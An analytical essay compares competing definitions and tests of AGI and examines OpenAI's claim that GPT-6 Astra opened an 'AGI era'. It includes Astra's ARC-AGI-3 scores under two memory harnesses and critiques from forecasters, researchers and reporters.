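None of these rules measures how general a model is, although several apply only to models with some generality. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data and designed for "generality of output". Neither law specifies how much generality is enough or how to test for it. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria measure compute and output type, and they set a very low bar for generality, because a model can produce fluent text and still be bad at most of the things people do.

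In places, the rules focus on specific domains rather than general ability. Executive Order 14110 set its lowest compute threshold, a thousandth of the main one, for models trained mainly on biological data, because a narrow model can be dangerous. The criteria in Executive Order 14409 cover only cyber capabilities, so a system that can only hack might qualify under its wording.

AGI depends on how broad and how strong a system's abilities are compared with people's, so crossing one of these thresholds is very weak evidence of progress toward it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss AGI briefly, as an uncertain possibility that experts define in different ways, and do not use it in any of their proposed thresholds. The developer of the invented model could spend the last 10% of compute training it only on tax law. The model would then count as a frontier model in California, even though it might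 well have become slightly worse at everything else.

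## What would count as AGI, and can it be tested?

Definitions of AGI differ on which people to compare AI with, which tasks to include and how large a lead over people AI needs. These differences go back to the origin of the term. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and could do almost any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the book emphasised learning, including a system's ability to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Current definitions still tend to stress either what a system can do or how well it learns.

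### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research group that tests AI models, quotes this definition in its survey of the term. In principle, someone could test for AGI by listing everything people do for money, weighting each task by what it pays, and checking whether AI does more than half of the total better than people do. But the charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, or whether physical work counts. If it does, even a highly intelligent system would struggle to pass if it couldn't control a robot.

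What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes with prices. Once AI does a task for almost nothing, people pay little for it, and it becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work. The work that stays expensive is mostly the work AI does badly, so AI could take over one task after another without ever doing most economically valuable work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition that avoids some of these difficulties. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The definition uses human performance in 2025 as its baseline, so the standard doesn't change. But nobody has built a test that covers every occupation.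 The institute's forecasting question depends instead on whether more than half of its panel of experts and forecasters agree that such a system exists.

The Remote Labor Index is a much smaller test of the same kind of ability. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human graders compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to The Decoder.

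That is a rapid improvement, but it is well short of "most", and the projects are easier to automate than whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer who receives a clear brief and delivers a finished animation has done only part of what an employee does, so even a score near 100% would not show that AI could replace professionals. By the charter's definition, AGI had probably not arrived by late 2026.

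OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Several models arguably qualify already if "generally" means on average across school and university subjects, but one persistent weakness is enough to disqualify a system if it means in nearly every respect. OpenAI attached no test to the phrase, so no observation could settle whether a system meets the description.

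### Levels, then profiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes replacing a single threshold for AGI with levels. It rates a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The ratings depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Physical abilities add to generality, but a system can be AGI without them.

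"Emerging" AGI, the lowest level, roughly matches an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the higher levels. "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. A system can also reach a high level in a narrow area. For example, AlphaGo was a Virtuoso at the board game Go.

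On this scale, the chatbots of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI. Newer models might well be Competent, since they write, program and analyse documents better than many professionals. To confirm that, someone would have to compare a model with the median skilled adult on a broad sample of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not supply. Their scale also has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five. The criticism seems right, because the hard cases are systems that do well on 60% or 80% of tasks, and both count as "most".

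In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to make the missing measurements. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones that can't have been in its training data. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms.

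The new framework compares a system with ordinary adults on tests of underlying abilities, whereas the levels require a Competent AGI to match the median skilled translator at translation. A system could therefore beat the ordinary adult on all ten faculties and still be a poor translator. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real-world settings, but they set no score at which they would call it AGI. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty.

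The framework's published profiles cover only imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition mostly didn't exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create the missing tests. The framework is probably the best plan for a test of AGI so far, but the published version is not enough to determine whether any actual model qualifies.

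### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize, an organisation that makes tests of reasoning and learning, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, a system that had memorised all of medicine and law could still fail if it needed a million examples to learn a new card game.

Because the definition includes the word "any", one skill that people pick up quickly and AI doesn't is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but no finite set of tests can show that no such skill remains. ARC Prize therefore looks for what it calls the "residual gap". It builds puzzles and games that ordinary people can learn but that are difficult for AI, and replaces them once AI has caught up. ARC-AGI-3, its interactive test, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes, which reflects how much experience the player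 needs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency, but ARC Prize does not call the model AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The next tests may measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which means AI speeding up the research that produces its successors. Most people can't do frontier AI research either, so if these were the only abilities AI still lacked, whether it met the definition would depend on whether "a human" means a typical person or the best one.

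### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper scores AI systems on ten domains of ability, each worth 10%, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of ability tests.

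| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

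Each domain is split into smaller parts, such as retrieval's 6% for fluency (quickly listing uses for a pencil, for example) and 4% for not making things up. Both models scored 4% for fluency and 0% for not making things up. The memory storage questions test everyday recall, such as whether a system can remember the name of someone it met yesterday or the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend.

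This definition comes with more detailed instructions than the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions by how well they can settle a disputed claim, rates this approach highly for its tested methods and its precise choice of whom to compare AI with, but notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. Grading also depends partly on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and they expect different graders to give somewhat different scores.

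Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the domains equally, and they say other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total score, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and be badly impaired by what they call "amnesia". A full score is fairly demanding because it requires mastery in every domain, which many people with degrees don't have.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their website for the score still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official figure for any 2026 model. The hardest decision for a new grader would be whether to count notes and search as memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model can keep notes and search its earlier messages in the coding tool Codex when a long session fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Such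 notes might let a system answer many of the questions about yesterday's conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and document search as workarounds that hide the lack of real memory. Full marks for memory storage alone would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 67%.

Burnell and colleagues would count the notes, because they recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

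### AGI as a checklist

Forecasters need a definition that a referee can apply years later. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| Question | Condition | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a fairly easy, text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Reportedly met by GPT-4.5 |
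| Weakly general | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to (Winograd schemas) | Reportedly met by GPT-3 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Reportedly met by GPT-4 |
| Weakly general | Explore all of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Outstanding in February 2026 |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | No widely accepted pass |
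| General | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot | Not met |
| General | Average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject | Average met; the minimum is less certain |
| General | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report it |

The first three entries follow a count by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, reported in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credits three different models, but the question requires a single one. That matters little in practice, since newer models could surely do what GPT-3 did. A rule that the system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams is a bigger problem. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a strict referee could reject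 nearly every model.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site, also requires "a single unified software system". A chess program, a chatbot and a robot controller joined together would therefore not count as AGI.

A checklist can settle a bet without measuring what people wanted to know. The last unmet requirement in the easier question, which asks about "weakly general" AI, may be playing a 1984 video game, a skill with little commercial value. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, also repeats a warning that a system could pass every test in the harder question and still be too poor at acting on its own to replace workers. In mid-2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. Some of that gap is presumably due to the harder question's robotics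 requirement.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would have no automatic right to what came afterwards. OpenAI publicly used its charter's definition, which left the board plenty of discretion, and the board had a strong financial reason to use that discretion.

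The two companies reportedly also agreed later on a financial test, which defined AGI as AI that can generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but it doesn't show whether a system is general. Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as an example of a narrow technology that has earned billions.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. The companies did not publish the test that the panel would apply.

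A joint statement by OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 February 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was finished, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. The payments now depended on dates and a cap instead of a question that nobody knew how to answer. When OpenAI welcomed its customers to "the AGI era" in September, the phrase no longer affected what it owed Microsoft.

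### Other names for the goal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", partly because he dislikes the associations of "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. This is a much higher standard than matching a well-educated adult, the standard used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is also more specific than the definition in OpenAI's charter, although there is no agreed test for being smarter than a Nobel laureate.

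Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all areas of thought, so it should come after AGI. Zuckerberg described it mainly by what it would do for its users, such as helping them reach their goals, which is hard for outsiders to test.

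The most lenient definition in recent use comes from the consultancy Forrester, which in 2025 defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the first of its four stages. Unlike most people who announce AGI, Forrester wrote down its criteria a year in advance. But the first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which is an odd use of "general". Forrester also concedes that what Astra learns during a session "dies with the run".

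### One system, judged by every definition

Suppose a company builds a system called Abacus that is better than any human at mathematics and programming. It does other mental tasks as well as a competent professional, if the task fits into one working session. It remembers almost nothing from one session to the next, and it can't control a robot.

| Definition | Is Abacus AGI? | Deciding factor |
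|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Many jobs are physical or build on months of experience |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Arguable | The phrase has no test |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | A competent professional is not at the 90th percentile |
| DeepMind levels (2023) | Probably, at the Competent level | It matches the median skilled adult on most tasks |
| DeepMind profile (2026) | No verdict | It is far below the median in memory, and perhaps in learning |
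| ARC Prize | No, if acquiring a skill includes keeping it | It has to relearn each skill |
| Hendrycks score | No, about 91% | It loses nine points on memory storage |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Probably | It could learn the Atari game in one long session |
| Metaculus, general | No | It can't build the model car |
| $100 billion in profit | Possibly | Superhuman programming could sell very well |
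| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | It can't work alone for weeks |
| Forrester, first stage | Yes | Learning within a session is enough |

Abacus's superhuman mathematics hardly affects these results. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks score, so Abacus can't raise that mark by surpassing every living mathematician, and programming isn't one of the score's ten domains. The profit test is the only one in the table that such an uneven system might do well on mainly because of its strengths.

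The 91% assumes full marks in nine domains and 1% out of 10% for memory storage. It also depends on adding the domains together, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. If a grader instead multiplied the ten scores, each as a fraction of its maximum, and took the tenth root, Abacus would get

(1^9 × 0.1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.79

or 79%. With no memory storage at all, it would get 90% by addition and zero by multiplication. Anyone who thinks that an AI without memory can't be generally intelligent should prefer multiplication, but zero seems a harsh mark for something that can do most professional work until the end of the day.

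Now suppose the company adds a searchable notebook. The model is the same, but the system can look up what happened last week. Burnell and colleagues would test it with the notebook, and its memory score would rise. The system would also be more likely to meet the charter's definition, since an employer cares whether it gets the work done, however it stores its memories. Hendrycks and colleagues might still consider the notebook a workaround. Whether such a system counts as AGI could depend more on the harness than on the model.

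### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that it would matter little if a company crossed one of these lines. When the first atomic bomb exploded, anyone could observe the result and governments had to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan expect nothing comparable from AGI, because AI changes an economy only as businesses learn to use it, and they think that takes decades. They also argue that an announcement of AGI would not help companies decide what to buy or governments decide what to regulate.

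In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term makes researchers appear to share an aim when they don't, and hides choices about which abilities are worth building and for whom. The definitions they collect range from flexible, reliable intelligence comparable with a human's to outdoing the smartest people at every cognitive skill. They would prefer researchers to pursue many specific, openly stated goals instead of AGI.

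Recent events mostly support these critics. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to write a contract that used AGI as a trigger, then gave up on that trigger. In October 2026, the annual State of AI Report ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade that prediction, Lee (2026) contrasts the report with the Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote down its definition before asking for dates. If a company announces AGI in 2027, the prediction will be correct by Forrester's standard but may still be wrong by everyone else's.

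The best reply is that people can tell whether they are getting closer to a goal without defining it exactly. Doctors have no exact definition of perfect health, but they can tell that a patient whose sight, hearing and heart have all improved is healthier. Similarly, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains of the Hendrycks scores, so its total is higher under any weighting that counts the domains in which it improved. People who disagree about the definition of AGI can therefore agree that GPT-5 is closer to it, at least if they accept the ten domains.

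That agreement disappears when a new model improves in some domains and gets worse in others. If a model gains three points in visual processing and loses two in reasoning, it is closer to AGI if the two domains are weighted equally, but further away if reasoning counts twice as much. Even a clear overall gain doesn't show how far away AGI is. GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4, but none in memory storage, and nobody knows whether the remaining 43 points will take as much work as the first 57 or far more.

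Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is also weaker when applied to some narrower milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can do all AI research without people. A government would have good reason to respond immediately to either one, even if the system had no long-term memory and didn't meet half the definitions in the table.

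## Why did OpenAI say that GPT-6 Astra opened the AGI era?

People had connected OpenAI's models with AGI before. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tried an early version of the model on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and thought it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Their evidence was mostly striking examples, and they also described weaknesses such as poor planning. GPT-4 later got only 27% on the score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which is consistent with calling it incomplete.

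OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more reserved about GPT-5 in August 2025. When CNBC asked him about the model, he said that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). He thought the term was losing relevance because rapid progress had made it harder to define. Fortune (2025) found this retreat striking, since AGI was part of OpenAI's founding mission and had helped the company raise billions of dollars. The term also still mattered legally because of the clause in the Microsoft agreement. Fortune cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later.

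### What Brockman said and what OpenAI wrote

OpenAI launched Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026, at first for a limited group of organisations. In a briefing for reporters, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The New Stack reported these remarks, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reproduces them. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

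Brockman was more definite about his own opinion. "I think we're there," he said, although he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified. The Washington Post reported these words, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) repeats them. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes Brockman as leaving the decision to users. Brockman expected people to look back in a couple of years and ask when someone had really created AGI. He thought the answer would be around the time of the launch, and that "it might be about this model", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

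None of these remarks includes a definition, so reporters supplied their own. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Next Web used the looser "generally smarter than humans". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalled a definition that required AI to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is much stricter than "most". These differences could leave readers with three different ideas of what Brockman had claimed.

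The main text of OpenAI's written announcement, as of 5 September, doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. Most of the post is about practical work such as filling in forms, writing code and preparing spreadsheets. But Brockman's remarks at the briefing were more than his private opinion. He was speaking as the company's president at the launch of its main product, and he must have known that his remark about AGI would make the headlines.

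Two days earlier, the technology podcast Sources had released an interview with Altman, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring AGI would have no significance. He said OpenAI's staff talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

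Altman and Brockman disagreed less than these quotations suggest. Both thought that current models were at or near a level many people would accept as AGI, and neither thought there was a clear line to cross. They differed mainly in how they used the term. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) describes a Forbes profile in which Altman also used the word "spiritual". He first told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close. A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. Altman used "spiritual" to mean that his claim was not literally true, whereas Brockman seems to have believed his own.

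### Brockman's reasons

Brockman's main reason was computer use, which means operating a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. Until recently, an AI agent usually needed a "connector", a custom link to each program it worked with. Many programs have no interface for such links, and others expose only some of their functions. A model that can read the screen and click in the right places doesn't need a connector, because it can use the same controls a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI's founders had talked in 2015 about training such an agent, and he called the result "almost this universal connector".

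This is a real kind of generality, because it greatly widens the range of tasks a model can attempt. But a model that can open any program may still use it badly. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 72.6% on one set of computer tasks, which was better than its predecessor but still left many failures. It also can't do work that happens away from a computer.

Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise. Forlini reports that by the launch, Brockman thought it had come in bits and pieces. In an interview recorded before the launch, he told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The word "era" suits that view because an era can begin without anyone agreeing on the date. It also makes the claim very difficult to disprove, because even if a critic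 shows that Astra falls short, the next model could still cross the threshold.

In the same interview, Brockman said that it didn't matter much whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes. He cared whether it could learn and adapt to what its user needed. On this view, the imaginary system Abacus would no longer have its worst weakness if it could keep notes.

Astra's training run was also OpenAI's biggest so far and its first to use more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research executive, told reporters that OpenAI's tests during training pointed to a larger gain over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than Sol had made over earlier ones. Earlier models also helped supervise the training, which Siegler thought might matter far more than any declaration of AGI, since it was a step toward recursive self-improvement.

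### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The evidence that attracted the most attention was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's interactive test. Brockman posted on launch day that the test was "now saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum for it to distinguish the best models.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games that its designers made by hand. A player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The player has to try actions, see what changes on the screen, work out the rules and use them to finish the level. Later levels often add something new, so the player has to keep what still applies and revise the rest. The designers left out language and other cultural knowledge as far as they could, to stop models from relying on facts learned in training.

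In one game, for example, the player controls a container of paint. One action rotates it and another dips it. The aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen by turning the container the right way and then dipping it. Within six moves, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified what both actions did, but it never inferred that it should combine them to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

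Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It didn't select them for skill at puzzles. They tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $115, plus $5 for each game they completed. Between them, they solved every game. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median person who finished a level took 40 actions, a model that took 400 would have solved it too, but with ten times as much trial and error, and ARC Prize wants the score to show that difference. The score doesn't count time, electricity or money.

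Top models did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games to find out why, and found that both models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves. Winning a level was also poor evidence that a model had learned anything. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required a correct understanding of the game.

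### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other on the test's semi-private games, which developers can't freely practise on. ARC Prize published results for every setting of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
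|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward the notes it chooses to write. If it works out something useful on move 12 but doesn't write it down, it may have to work it out again on move 13. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the record when a game gets long. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, which fits the idea that the model was repeating less work. Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, costing between about $17,000 and $23,000 each,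 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for Standard runs.

Memory affected Astra's score more than effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. Changing the effort moved the score by only about three points with the adapter, compared with 45 points with the Standard harness. Astra's earlier reasoning apparently contained most of what it needed to play well, provided it could still access that reasoning.

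ARC Prize considers both results valid because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same simple interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Any developer who uses OpenAI's API can use those features. OpenAI disclosed the different setup in a footnote and said the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

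The adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, because a person who plays one of these games remembers the previous move without writing it down. But ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test with the Standard harness, and Astra was far from doing that.

The most widely reported scores were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparing them is misleading because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage used the uneven comparison. Some reports give Astra's Standard score as 66%, which François Chollet of ARC Prize posted, but the published table lists 62.7%.

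The launch figures caused some further suspicion because they kept changing. OpenAI's advance materials gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, as Franzen reported, and the published announcement gave 99.9%. That change is probably innocent, since 98.6% matches the result at maximum effort and 99.9% the result at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any setting. Other changes are harder to explain. According to The Next Web, Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered measures. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. None of this affects the ARC-AGI-3 results, which ARC Prize published itself.

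### From the score to AGI

ARC Prize also reported that, in the maximum-effort adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, so the result is somewhat more impressive than a comparison with all testers would be.

It also surprised ARC Prize, which had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because even a model that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. That is still true of programs that try everything. Astra, however, wasted few moves once it understood a game. It wrote itself compact notes, almost like a small programming language, that recorded where each object was, how the objects interacted and which actions should come next.

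Someone who wanted to get from this result to AGI could argue as follows:

1. AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is ARC Prize's definition.
2. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player acquires skills that are new to it.
3. Astra needed fewer actions than people did.
4. Astra is therefore AGI.

The third step is sound, at least with the adapter. But the first step requires "any skill", while the second concerns only skill at a particular kind of game. The games are small, always respond the same way to the same action, and have a definite end. Learning to calm an angry customer is different, because the same words work on one person and fail on another, and it isn't always clear afterwards whether they worked. A player could be better than people at all 135 games and still be slow to learn how to calm a customer.

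"As efficiently" also has a narrower meaning in the test than in ordinary speech, and Astra was more efficient than people only in its use of actions. The run in which it beat the human baseline cost $17,332. Even if that run had covered all 135 games, it would have cost about $128 per game, ten times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid people for each game they attempted, before bonuses. An expensive AGI would still be AGI, and prices will probably fall.

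A result from August gives another reason for caution. Franzen reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that scored 100% on the test's 25 public games. According to The Next Web, the harness used Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% without it. Developers can study the public games in advance, so this was an easier test than the one Astra took. Still, if a model that few people called AGI can get a perfect score with a good enough harness, a near-perfect score isn't a reliable sign of AGI.

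ARC Prize stood by its earlier warning that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, one of its co-founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The score is better evidence against the objection that models of this kind can't learn an unfamiliar task without far more practice than a person needs. That objection looked strong in the spring, when the best models scored below 1%, but was much weaker by September.

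The charter's definition requires different evidence, and OpenAI supplied less of it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI may have preferred newer tests, but without a result from GDPval or a similar benchmark, readers of the launch materials had little basis for judging whether Astra outperformed people at most paid work.

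### How people reacted

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on social media the following Monday that "AGI has arrived". Huang knows the industry well, but Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells companies the chips for training models like Astra. The post, as Information Age quotes it, doesn't mention a test or a definition.

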